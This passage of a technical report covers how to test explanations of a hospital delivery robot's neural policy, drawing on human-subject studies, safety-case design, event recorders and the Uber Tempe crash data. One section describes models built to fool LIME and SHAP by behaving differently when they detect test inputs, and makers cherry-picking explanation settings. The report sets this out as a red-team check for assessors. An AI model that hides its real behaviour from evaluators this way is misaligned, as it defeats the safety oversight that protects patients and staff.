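The hospital can avoid the problem by asking the nurse to step out of the corridor. But her shadow, dark uniform and reflection disappear with her, and the light may also go off if a motion sensor controls it. The assessor therefore cannot tell from her removal alone whether the robot was responding to her or to one of these other changes. Removing her can also make a real cause look irrelevant. If a robot slows for either a person or a mat, it will still slow when the nurse leaves and the mat stays. The assessor should therefore also test the robot with the person but no mat, and with neither.

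### Planting a false cue

In all these checks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, but engineers can create a case where they do. They add a yellow sticker to every training image in which the robot slowed, and to no others, then train a copy of the network on the full set of images. The copy may ignore the sticker, so they next confirm that it uses it, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* advises. If the copy slows in 96 of 100 corridors that are empty except for a sticker, an explanation method should identify the sticker as the reason.

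The person who runs the method should not know which networks learned the cue. Suppose she uses images that contain a sticker to examine 20 copies trained with stickers and 20 trained without. If she reports that the sticker matters in 18 of the sticker-trained copies and 1 of the others, the method detects this cue well. If she reports that it matters in 18 of the sticker-trained copies and 15 of the others, the method mostly highlights stickers whether or not the network uses them.

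This check catches methods that look reasonable but miss a known shortcut. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of unit tests for explanation methods, explains that without known answers, most measures show only that one method does better than another, and both may be poor.

A sticker, however, is easy to find because it has sharp edges and a fixed place. A heat map that reveals it may still miss brightness, which is spread over the whole image. Engineers should plant cues like the ones they worry the network uses, such as brighter corridors, dark clothing or reflections on the floor. Even then, success shows only that the method can find such cues in a copy of the network, and the robot's real network may rely on something nobody thought to plant.

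Maier and colleagues offer a different source of known answers by rebuilding the Atari 2600 games console as a program that gradient-based explanation methods can analyse. The program exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. Researchers can look up how it produced any pixel and compare that with an explanation. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown that gradients work on the console but have not ranked explanation methods. The console was also designed by hand, so a method that explains it correctly might still fail on a network trained on camera images.

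### Repeating the explanation

An explanation should not change for no reason. What a change means depends on what the assessor varied.

If an explanation method gives a different result when it is rerun on the same network and scene with new random numbers, the difference is an error of the method. Using more samples usually reduces this error. *IMPACT-VLA* estimates each input's contribution from 128 random orderings. In small artificial tasks where the exact contributions could be computed, the average error with 128 orderings was below 0.03, and the correlation between the estimated and exact rankings was above 0.89.

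If engineers retrain the network with new random starting weights or new data, a different explanation may be correct. One network may have learned to slow down for people and the next to slow down for dark clothing, even if both pass the same tests. The assessor must therefore repeat the removal tests on the new network to tell whether the method or the robot has changed.

She should also try nearby inputs, for example by moving the nurse five centimetres or dimming the light slightly. If the speed stays the same but the explanation switches from the nurse to a window, she should trust neither explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) includes a similar measure, which makes 20 small random changes to each input.

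Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is true of the network. A display that always shows "Slowing for the person ahead" is stable, and so is a method that makes the same mistake every time.

### Trying to make a bad policy look good

A maker under pressure to sell its robot may search for a reassuring explanation, and the assessor needs to know how easily it could find one. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that misled both of these explanation methods. The methods feed a model altered inputs, which often look unlike real data, and the classifiers were built to detect them. The classifiers discriminated on real people's data but used a harmless feature on the altered data, so the harmless feature appeared in the explanations.

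A robot's policy could do the same by slowing only for mats in ordinary images, but responding to people whenever it detected the grey patches used in a deletion test. Heat maps made with such patches would highlight the person, and a deletion test with the same patches would confirm the heat maps. Physically removing the mat from the corridor would reveal that the policy normally slows for mats, because the camera image would contain no sign of editing.

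A maker can get this result without tampering with the policy. Most explanation methods have settings, and Huber and colleagues openly tried 4,918 combinations to give each method a fair chance of scoring well. They tuned the settings on 10 game situations before testing on 1,000. A maker could also try thousands of settings, then show the assessor the most reassuring map. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) cites legal research that raises a similar concern, that providers can pick explanations that are hard to contest.

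The assessor can test for this by giving an independent team a robot that slows only for mats. The team has to produce an explanation that names the person as the reason for slowing, using only the methods and settings the maker is allowed to use. If the team succeeds by choosing a convenient baseline, layer or set of example images, the assessor should fix that choice in advance and let the team try again. If the team fails, the result is only weak evidence that the method is safe from manipulation, because a more skilful team might succeed.

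### How far the measures agree

Researchers have many formulas for scoring faithfulness, mostly variants of the removal test, and the scores often conflict. *DocXEval* (2026) compared such formulas on models that process documents. Five ranked explanation methods in much the same order, and a sixth correlated moderately with most of these, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Two did not correlate with any of the others. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proposes a measure that builds a predictor from the explanation and tests it on fresh data. Across 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the measure's rankings of four explanation methods correlated at only 0.452 and 0.433 with those of two established measures.

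Results are no better for control policies. Huber and colleagues found that no method did well on all four versions of the insertion test, and that in two games random maps initially beat every method on one version. Results from randomising the weights can also contradict those from the removal test. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, which does badly when they randomise the weights, clearly outperformed several gradient methods when they blurred parts of the image.

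*DeepFaith* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that ten common measures share an underlying consistency, and that under certain conditions a single ideal explanation would score best on all of them. But assessors will only ever see imperfect explanations, and this does not settle which of two imperfect ones is better.

Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and they attribute such disagreements to different ideas of what an explanation claims. Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows a person, a mat and a lamp that makes the mat shine. The robot slows by these amounts:

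| What remains in the scene | Slowing (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Person, mat and lamp | 0.6 |
| Person only | 0.3 |
| Mat only | 0.1 |
| Person and lamp | 0.3 |
| Mat and lamp | 0.5 |

The person is the named object in one explanation, and the mat is the named object in the other. Two tests rank these explanations differently, and both results are correct. When only the named object is kept, the person scores higher, producing 0.3 of the slowing alone while the mat produces 0.1. When only the named object is removed, the mat scores higher, because the slowing falls to 0.3 without the mat but only to 0.5 without the person.

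*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. The hospital can go further because it knows which error could hurt someone. This robot slows for a person only half as much in a corridor without a shiny mat as in one with a mat, so the hospital should judge explanations on the case without a mat, whatever their average score.

### Three hundred corridors without a person

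Suppose the maker's explanation is "The robot slows because of the person." The assessor draws 300 scenes at random from a list of the hospital's corridors, times of day, lighting, floor coverings and obstacles. In each scene, she confirms that the robot slows when it approaches a person. She then repeats the approach without the person, keeping the lights on by hand. If the robot still slows, the scene contradicts the explanation.

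If the true rate of contradictions is p, the chance of seeing at most k of them in n independent scenes is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenes out of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. With no contradictions, the sum reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the figure of 299 approaches for the hospital's contract, so 300 scenes give a bound of about 1%.

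| Contradictions | Upper bound after 300 scenes | Scenes needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

Three contradictions in 300 are an observed rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be twice as high. An assessor who requires a bound of 1% would therefore reject the explanation.

The bound applies only to scenes like those on the list. If a robot also slows for mats, its behavior will contradict the explanation about 30 times if a tenth of the scenes contain a mat, but may never do so if the list contains no mats. The test can also miss a rare cue by chance. If one scene in 200 contains a mirror, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 does.

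The calculation also assumes that the scenes are independent. If the assessor visits 30 places and repeats each approach ten times, the robot may behave the same way on every repeat. In the worst case she has only 30 separate results, and if she finds no contradictions, the upper bound is 9.5%. The bound is also higher for small groups of scenes. If only 15 of the 300 scenes involve someone in a wheelchair and she finds no contradictions in them, the contradiction rate for that group could still be as high as 18%.

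The bound also does not cover deliberate interference. In *xSRL* (2024), a study of explanations for safety-critical agents, a score for how well the explanations captured one agent's actions fell to 42.8% under attack. A random sample of ordinary corridors would not reveal such a weakness.

Removing the person from the scene can reveal that the robot slows for something else, but it can't reveal the most dangerous error, which is failing to slow for some people. To test for that error, the assessor needs another set of scenes in which a person is present but the suspected cues are absent (no mat, pale clothes, dim light). The assessor uses the same table and records a contradiction whenever the robot keeps its speed.

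### Setting the limit

The hospital and the assessor should set the limit together, because the hospital knows who uses its corridors and how badly a collision could hurt them, and the assessor has to answer for the approval. The maker should not set it alone, since a loose limit helps it sell the robot. Shanklin and colleagues likewise hold that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the purpose of the explanation, the institution that uses it and the values at stake. A regulator could add a minimum for all hospital robots.

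The limit should depend on how much harm the error could cause. If the robot passes 200 people a day and fails to slow for 1% of them, two people a day depend on the laser scanner. At 0.1%, it would be one person every five days, but demonstrating that rate takes 2,995 scenes without a contradiction. At five minutes a scene, that is about 250 hours of testing, compared with 25 hours for 300 scenes. The hospital might accept 5% for needless slowing, which only causes delay, and use most of its testing time to check for failures to slow. It could run many of the scenes in simulation if a sample of them gave the same results in the real corridor.

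The assessor should fix the limit in writing before the tests begin. Otherwise, someone who has already seen three contradictions can set the limit at 3%, and any explanation can pass. She should also fix the list of scenes, the definition of slowing, the settings of the explanation method and the number of attempts. An explanation with a true contradiction rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 scenes without a contradiction. If the maker may try five times, with new scenes each time, and report the best result, the chance rises to 22%.

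A limit fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, for example if the tests reveal a danger nobody had considered. The assessor may then change the limit, but she should record the reason and draw new scenes. The same applies if the maker corrects the explanation. After three contradictions near the lifts, the maker might write, "The robot slows for people, and for the metal strips in front of the lifts." This new explanation may well be true, but the maker wrote it to fit the old scenes, so only new ones can test it.

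## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can be true of the network and still mislead the people who read it. They may misunderstand the wording, overlook the line that matters or trust the explanation too much. To find out whether it misleads people, researchers have to give it to people who must make a decision and count how often they decide correctly.

### True rules that people misread

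Some engineers write a robot's rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities may change over time. For the delivery robot, a rule might be:

G(d < 2 → F[0, 0.5] (v ≤ 0.3))

At every moment (G), if the nearest person is less than 2 metres away, the robot's speed must be at most 0.3 metres per second at some point in the next half second (F). A robot could satisfy this rule by slowing to 0.3 metres per second for an instant every half second and speeding up in between, so the rule is less safe than it looks.

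In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people notice such gaps. They found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret rules of this kind, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. In their experiment, 62 adults each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each case, they decided whether a set of rules guaranteed that the robot's team would win, allowed it to lose, or was impossible to satisfy.

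Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were sound, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants usually recognized sound rules, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake for an assessor. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan.

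The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score slightly higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred rules in plain English to formulas and decision trees, yet the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The result does not rule out readable policies, since reading one speed off a small tree is easier than checking every possible plan, but developers should test such policies on readers too.

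In a follow-up, also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither version did significantly better than no active learning.

### Designing the test

The participants should be the people who will use the explanation, but many studies use whoever is available. *HEXAR* (2026) used three of its co-authors, who worked independently and did not know which system had produced which text. They judged that their system named the root cause of a robot's problem in 97% of cases. This is useful evidence about the text, but it does not show that a porter would understand it. *xSRL* recruited 270 students and online workers, who lack an assessor's training and will not be held responsible for an approval.

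The test task should be a decision that the person receiving the explanation actually has to make. For operators, it could follow *Mirror Eyes* (2025), in which participants told a robot which object to put on which plate, then watched for mistakes. The robot might make an early error by picking up the wrong object, or a late error by putting the right object on the wrong plate. Porters could similarly watch the delivery robot approach people and press a button when they think it will not slow down.

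A test of whether engineers can use an explanation needs a fault for them to find. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a simulated car drove normally until a certain event, then tried to hit other cars. The researchers told participants about the fault and asked them to work out what triggered it.

Another test asks people to predict what the system will do. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants saw five examples, then predicted an image classifier's answers for seven new ones. An easy extra question identified inattentive participants. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the next action may be easy to guess. Anyone would guess without an explanation that a hospital robot slows for a nurse in a bright corridor, so the test needs scenes where a sound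 policy and a faulty one behave differently.

Researchers should then randomly assign participants to at least three groups, with one receiving no explanation, one a true explanation and one a deliberately wrong explanation. If people decide as well with no explanation as with the true one, the true one adds nothing. If they decide as well with the wrong explanation as with the true one, the content does not matter, and perhaps the extra attention helped. If they decide worse with the wrong explanation than with none, they are believing it without checking. The researchers must tell participants about the deception afterwards.

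Another useful test compares the explanation with watching the robot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment in which people corrected a physical arm after an explanation, after watching it move, or with no guidance. If porters learn as much from watching a robot in the corridor for ten minutes as they do from an explanation, the hospital does not need the explanation.

The main measure is the number of correct decisions, but the total can hide a danger. Suppose operators watch 100 approaches, and the robot fails to slow in 20 of them:

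| | Lets the robot continue when it will slow | Stops the robot when it will not slow | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a display | 70 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 82% |
| With a display | 78 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 86% |

The display improves the total but leaves four more people in the path of a robot that does not slow.

Gyevnar and Towers describe response time as a noisy measure. But operators have limited time to decide, and even a correct decision is too late after five seconds.

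Researchers can measure misplaced confidence by asking people to give a probability with each answer and comparing it with how often they are right. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) used bets on the robot's success instead. Participants could earn money by guessing what the researchers would count as a success, so their bets may not reflect their own view of the robot. A hospital that uses bets should define success beforehand.

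### Why ratings do not answer the question

Asking people whether they trust or understand an explanation is much easier than testing whether they can use it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared such ratings with performance. They trained programs to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then asked 100 people to identify a program's goal from an explanation, a task in which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

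| Explanation | Average rating of understanding, out of 5 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 3.56 | 53.0% |
| Next action in words | 3.50 | 28.7% |
| Heat map | 3.23 | 22.5% |
| Rewards the program expects | 3.01 | 34.9% |

People felt they understood a description of the next action in words almost as well as the video, but they did little better than chance when they used the description. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With heat maps, they were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers and got about 24% of those right.

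The result shows that a hospital choosing a display by ratings could easily pick the wrong one. Explanations of the next action may still be useful for other purposes, since a program's overall goal is hard to infer from one move.

Ratings can also measure the wrong thing. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) showed 232 people a simulated self-driving car. Errors in the car's explanations lowered people's ratings of its driving ability, although the driving was identical. A maker may therefore be able to raise a robot's driving ratings by improving only the wording of its explanations.

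Ratings still have a use, because staff may ignore a display they dislike. But they cannot replace a count of correct decisions.

### Explanations that helped, and one teaching method that may not

Explanations help most clearly when the robot has already stopped. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 online workers a simulated robot that failed to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter. Each worker first diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then twelve more with either one of four types of explanation or none.

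Some explanations gave only the failed action, such as "Robot could not find the object." Others added the circumstances, such as "because the object is hidden from view". People who learned the circumstances improved significantly more at naming the cause than people who learned only the action or received no explanation. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation. Mentioning the last step that had worked also helped.

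In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. These explanations made people better at naming the cause, but the improvement in choosing a remedy narrowly missed statistical significance. Das and colleagues found no significant difference between these explanations and handwritten ones, though with only 12 to 15 people in each group, they could have failed to detect a sizeable difference.

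This approach would suit a delivery robot that has stopped outside a lift. A porter would have time to read "Stopped because a bed is blocking the lift door" and would know what to do. But Das and colleagues did not deliberately give anyone a false explanation, so the study cannot show whether people would have noticed one.

Teaching people a robot's general behaviour has proved harder. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a classroom method in which pupils correct a wrong answer. Participants watched two simulated robots on a grid and then practised. One group predicted the robots' paths, another also explained its predictions, and a third explained and corrected wrong paths. Of 39 participants, 30 returned a day or so later for a second test.

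The data supported none of the six hypotheses. The thesis still suggests that explaining and correcting improve memory, because both groups improved by the second test while the other group declined. With 8 to 12 people per group, these differences were not significant and could be chance. The tasks may also have hidden an effect, because participants did too well with one robot to improve much and too badly with the other to get much worse. The hospital should therefore try out its own task first and adjust the difficulty.

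### When explanations make people accept wrong actions

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from over-reliance, which is behaviour that results from too much trust. A porter may trust the robot and still watch it. He over-relies on it if he lets it keep driving towards someone because the display reads "Slowing for the person ahead".

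In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people were more likely to accept an AI's help when they trusted it more, and they over-relied on it most when they rated their trust at 9 or 10. A high trust score may therefore be a sign of over-reliance.

More information does not necessarily help people judge when to trust a system. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) presented people with a healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot and assume the person had forgotten something, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's judgement of when to rely on an AI.

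To detect over-reliance, researchers need to separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for 122 low-confidence questions. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people more accurate when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers showed no such imbalance, but their accuracy hardly improved.

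*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accepted wrong advice. Thirty people, mostly students, directed a simulated car through a city. At each junction, the car suggested a turn and justified it with a sentence, a heat map or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. People accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with heat maps. They took longest with decision trees but made fewer consecutive mistakes with them. People did not reliably perform best with the format they preferred.

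Another 60 people tested personalised explanations. When a program predicted that a person was about to make a mistake, it favoured the format that had worked best for them. Otherwise, it favoured the format they liked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions from this program than from one that followed only their preferences. But Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between this program and one that always used sentences, so the hospital could start with a single well-tested format.

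The researchers in these experiments wrote the explanations by hand, put a telltale feature such as the weather into the wrong ones, and trained participants to spot it. If a network slows a robot because of a floor mat but the display reads "Slowing for the person ahead", the explanation is wrong but has no such feature for users to spot.

Without a telltale sign, people need other evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment on judging factual claims in which participants commented that mismatches between an explanation and the evidence helped them understand the AI's reasoning. This was only a partial safeguard, because they still reported using the explanations in 48.1% of cases when the AI was wrong, compared with 55.5% when it was right. An assessor who can order a staged approach is better placed to check than an operator who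 has two seconds.

### The shortage of studies with engineers and assessors

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether engineers can use explanations of robots, and even fewer, if any, test this with safety assessors or regulators. In the study by Habiba and colleagues, eight Daimler Truck practitioners worked on requirements for explanations but did not use explanations to judge a system. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists a study with nine air traffic controllers, but that study measured acceptability and usability. The evidence on whether an assessor would reject a bad robot therefore comes from studies of other people and other systems.

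The closest match is an experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. Some networks were sound and others relied on a planted cue. The researchers warned only some participants about possible cues. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

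| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty networks. Heat maps and concept scores made people less favourable to them, but only enough to bring opinions to the neutral midpoint. People who saw the training images were equally neutral about sound and faulty networks. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty networks.

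Lighting may be harder to detect than these medians suggest. In separate technical tests, the explanation methods often revealed a visible text tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but did poorly with a blurred background, which is more like a change in lighting. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown cues after all, but it measures differences between explanations, not whether people notice them.

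### A study for the hospital robot

The hospital could adapt this experiment to test whether assessors can tell a sound policy from one that relies on lighting. Engineers would train one policy of each kind. They would then use staged tests to confirm that the sound policy slows for people in any light, and that the other slows in bright, empty corridors but not for people in dim ones. Both policies must perform equally well in ordinary tests, where motion sensors switch on the lights for everyone.

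Sixty safety assessors each review both policies in random order, as if two different makers had submitted them. The assessors do not know about the lighting or how many of the policies are faulty. Each policy's file contains the ordinary test results and videos. Twenty assessors receive no explanations, 20 receive true ones, and 20 receive false ones, in which the lighting-reliant policy appears to respond to the person and the sound policy to the lighting.

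An assessor has two hours to approve or refuse each policy for use in all corridors. She may request three recordings of staged approaches from a library that includes a person in a dim corridor. She also records her reason and the probability that the robot would slow for a person in dim light. The requests matter because a good explanation should help her choose the right test, and a careful assessor can use the same test to find out that an explanation is false.

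Possible results might look like this:

| Group | Approve the sound policy | Approve the lighting-reliant policy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| True explanation | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| False explanation | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

In this example, true explanations help considerably, but false ones make assessors approve the dangerous policy more often than no explanation does, so the hospital should show assessors only explanations that have passed the removal tests. If the group with true explanations had approved only 4 of 20 in each column, the explanations would have made assessors more suspicious without helping them tell the policies apart.

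After recording the decisions, the researchers tell every assessor that one policy may rely on lighting and let them revise their answers. An assessor who finds the fault only after this hint was able to read the explanation but had not thought of lighting, so a checklist of common cues might help. If an assessor still misses the fault, the explanation needs to be improved.

Twenty assessors per group are enough to detect only large effects. If true explanations cut approvals of the lighting-reliant policy from 60% to 20%, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% with the same probability would require about 95 assessors per group. Even if none of the 20 assessors given a true explanation approved this dangerous policy, the 95% upper bound on the approval rate among similar assessors would be 14%.

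Few hospitals could recruit that many assessors, so regulators and several makers might run the study together. They could rehearse it with engineering students to find unclear instructions, but should not count the students' answers as evidence about assessors.

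## Using explanations in the safety case and in accident investigation

Once an explanation has passed these tests, the maker can use it in the safety case. Its importance depends on which claim it supports and what would happen if the explanation were wrong. Investigators also need explanations after an accident, but they can get them only if the robot recorded the right data.

### A safety case for the hospital robot

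The maker's main claim might be: "The robot can carry closed containers along this hospital's ward corridors, at no more than 1 metre per second, with an acceptably low risk of injuring anyone." To support it, the maker argues for five smaller claims:

| Claim | Test evidence | Explanation evidence | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot slows to 0.3 metres per second within half a second when a person comes within 2 metres | Staged approaches by people on foot, with walking frames and in wheelchairs | None | The robot may not slow for some people |
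| It slows because of the person | Approaches that change only the person, the light, the floor or the clothing | A written account of what makes the robot slow, with the share of its predictions that proved wrong | The robot may have passed the other tests thanks to a cue that will disappear |
| If the network fails to slow the robot, the laser scanner limits the harm | Runs in which engineers force the network's output to full speed | None | One fault may disable both protections |
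| The corridors stay like those in the tests | Weekly counts of hard stops, and a register of changes to floors, lights and uniforms | A list of the cues the robot responds to | The hospital may change something important without realising it |
| The robot runs the version that the assessor examined | A comparison of the weights with the approved file | None | An update may have replaced the tested network |

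Only two of the five claims use an explanation. The staged approaches show how the robot behaves in the hospital now, and the explanation of why it slows gives the assessor a reason to expect the same behaviour after the hospital changes the floor or the uniforms. If too many predictions based on the explanation are wrong, she can still accept the first claim. She could approve the robot for the tested corridors and require new staged approaches after every such change.

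The claim about the scanner has to include the speed, about 0.7 metres per second, at which the robot would hit an approaching nurse if the network failed. The maker must either show that people, including frail patients, can tolerate such an impact or fit a longer-range scanner.

### How accurate the explanation has to be

When the maker claims that the robot slows because of the person, the explanation is direct evidence of safety. The claim fails if the explanation is false, so the explanation must first pass the removal tests within the limit the assessor set in advance.

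Engineers can use an explanation to find new test cases even if it might be wrong, because a wrong one wastes only some testing time. The results of those tests go into the safety case, which need not include the explanation. The maker should not cite heat maps that showed no shortcuts as evidence that the robot has none, unless the same method has found similar cues that engineers planted.

Explanations can also help the maker decide what to monitor in service. For example, if an explanation indicates that the robot slows late in dim corridors, and tests confirm this, the maker could add a light sensor that limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second wherever the light is too low. The maker should judge this monitor by how many late slowdowns it prevents and how often it slows the robot needlessly. If it would have prevented nine of the last ten late slowdowns, it is useful even if the network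 is actually responding to something else that occurs with dim light. The same two measures should be used to judge a monitor that reads the network's activations.

### What to repeat after an update

Retraining can change which cues the network uses, so the maker has to check the explanation again. Other changes require less work:

| Change | What to repeat | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Staged approaches with and without people; the explanation and its checks; named features, concept vectors and monitors that use them | Scanner and brake tests, if the robot's top speed and weight stay the same |
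| New floor, lighting or uniforms | Approaches that include the change | Scanner tests, unless the floor affects braking |
| New wording on the display | The trial with porters | Tests of the network |
| New scanner software | Scanner tests, including those with the network forced to full speed | The explanation of the network |

After retraining, the maker can start by running the new network on recordings of earlier near misses, which may reveal a bad update within minutes. Passing this test cannot justify approval on its own, because the maker may have trained the network on those recordings, so the assessor also needs scenes the maker has not seen.

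Frequent updates require a lot of testing time. If each update needs 300 approaches with a person and 300 without, at five minutes each, testing it takes 50 hours. Monthly updates would take 600 hours a year, and half-yearly updates would take 100. The hospital could accept fewer updates or run some of the approaches in simulation. Carmakers have the same problem, and GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates and their thresholds among the subjects that the UN group on automated driving has left for later work.

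### What the robot should record

To explain an action afterwards, an investigator runs the same network on the same input and then changes one thing at a time. The table shows how much storage one minute of data would need if the delivery robot computed ten actions a second from 224-by-224-pixel images. The figure for activations is based on one layer with 256 image patches and 4,096 numbers per patch.

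| Data | What an investigator can learn | Size per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Images exactly as the network received them | What was in view, and what to feed the network in a replay | 90 MB |
| Distances, wheel speeds and commands | What the robot was told to do and what it did | 0.05 MB |
| Model version and random numbers | Which network to run, and how to reproduce its choice | Under 0.1 MB |
| Activations of one layer | What information the layer contained | 1,260 MB |
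| Active features of that layer, about 50 per patch | Which named features were on | 31 MB |
| Stated reasoning | What the model wrote before it acted | About 0.1 MB |
| Outcome, such as contact, a scanner cut-off or a report from staff | Whether the action harmed anyone | Under 0.1 MB |

Activations take up the most space and are the easiest to leave out of the log, because engineers can recompute them from the images, the model version and the random numbers. The robot should still store them for a few steps, so that engineers can check whether the recomputed activations match the originals. The model's stated reasoning takes up almost no space, but the log should label it as text the model wrote.

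The maker must also keep the weights themselves. At two bytes per parameter, a network with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes per version. If the maker deletes an old version, nobody can replay the accidents it was involved in.

Privacy measures can interfere with replays. Blurring a patient's face changes the image, as does ordinary compression, and the network may then act differently. The hospital could keep an encrypted original for investigators and a blurred copy for everyone else. It could also delete recordings after 30 days unless someone has reported a problem, but the evidence would then be gone if a visitor first complained two months later.

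Storage is manageable if the robot saves only short clips. Twenty one-minute clips a day, at about 90 megabytes each, take up about 660 gigabytes a year. Choosing what triggers a clip is harder. Associations of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers told the UN group that sudden deceleration was too sensitive a trigger for recorders in heavy vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the delivery robot, this trigger would also miss the worst failure, in which the robot passes close to a nurse at full speed without decelerating. The robot should therefore also save a clip whenever a distance sensor registers something within 2 metres and, half a second later, the robot is still moving faster than 0.3 metres per second.

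### The "ethical black box"

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supported the idea but left open what to record, how often, for how long and how to protect privacy.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) offers a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect how the robot moves. One record identifies the robot and the person responsible for it, another describes what the memory contains, and the rest hold date-stamped operational data. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest operational records. The researchers built and tested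 versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

The draft would need additions to suit a robot with a neural policy. In the operational records, only the robot's clock time and a checksum are compulsory. Camera images, motor commands and the "robot decision code and reason" are all optional, so a recorder could comply without storing anything that explains an accident. The draft also has no separate field for the network's version, although makers can define their own fields.

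The checksum would reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new one. The robot could protect the records better by sending the hospital a cryptographic fingerprint of each clip as soon as it saves the clip. The hospital also has to stop the robot from overwriting the evidence. If the memory holds eight hours of recordings and the robot goes back to work after hitting someone, it will have overwritten the recording of the collision by the next shift.

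Winfield and colleagues also want robots to use the recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" They concede that this would break the one-way rule, since the robot's control system would have to read from the recorder. People still have to interpret the data after an accident (The Next Web, 2022). Two investigations of driverless cars show how much that interpretation depends on the software that produced the data.

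### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the records of the car's software. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes these entries:

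| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 19.8 |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | 19.9 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 20.0 |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 20.0 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | 19.9 |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 19.9 |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | 19.6 |
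| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 19.3 |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 18.1 |

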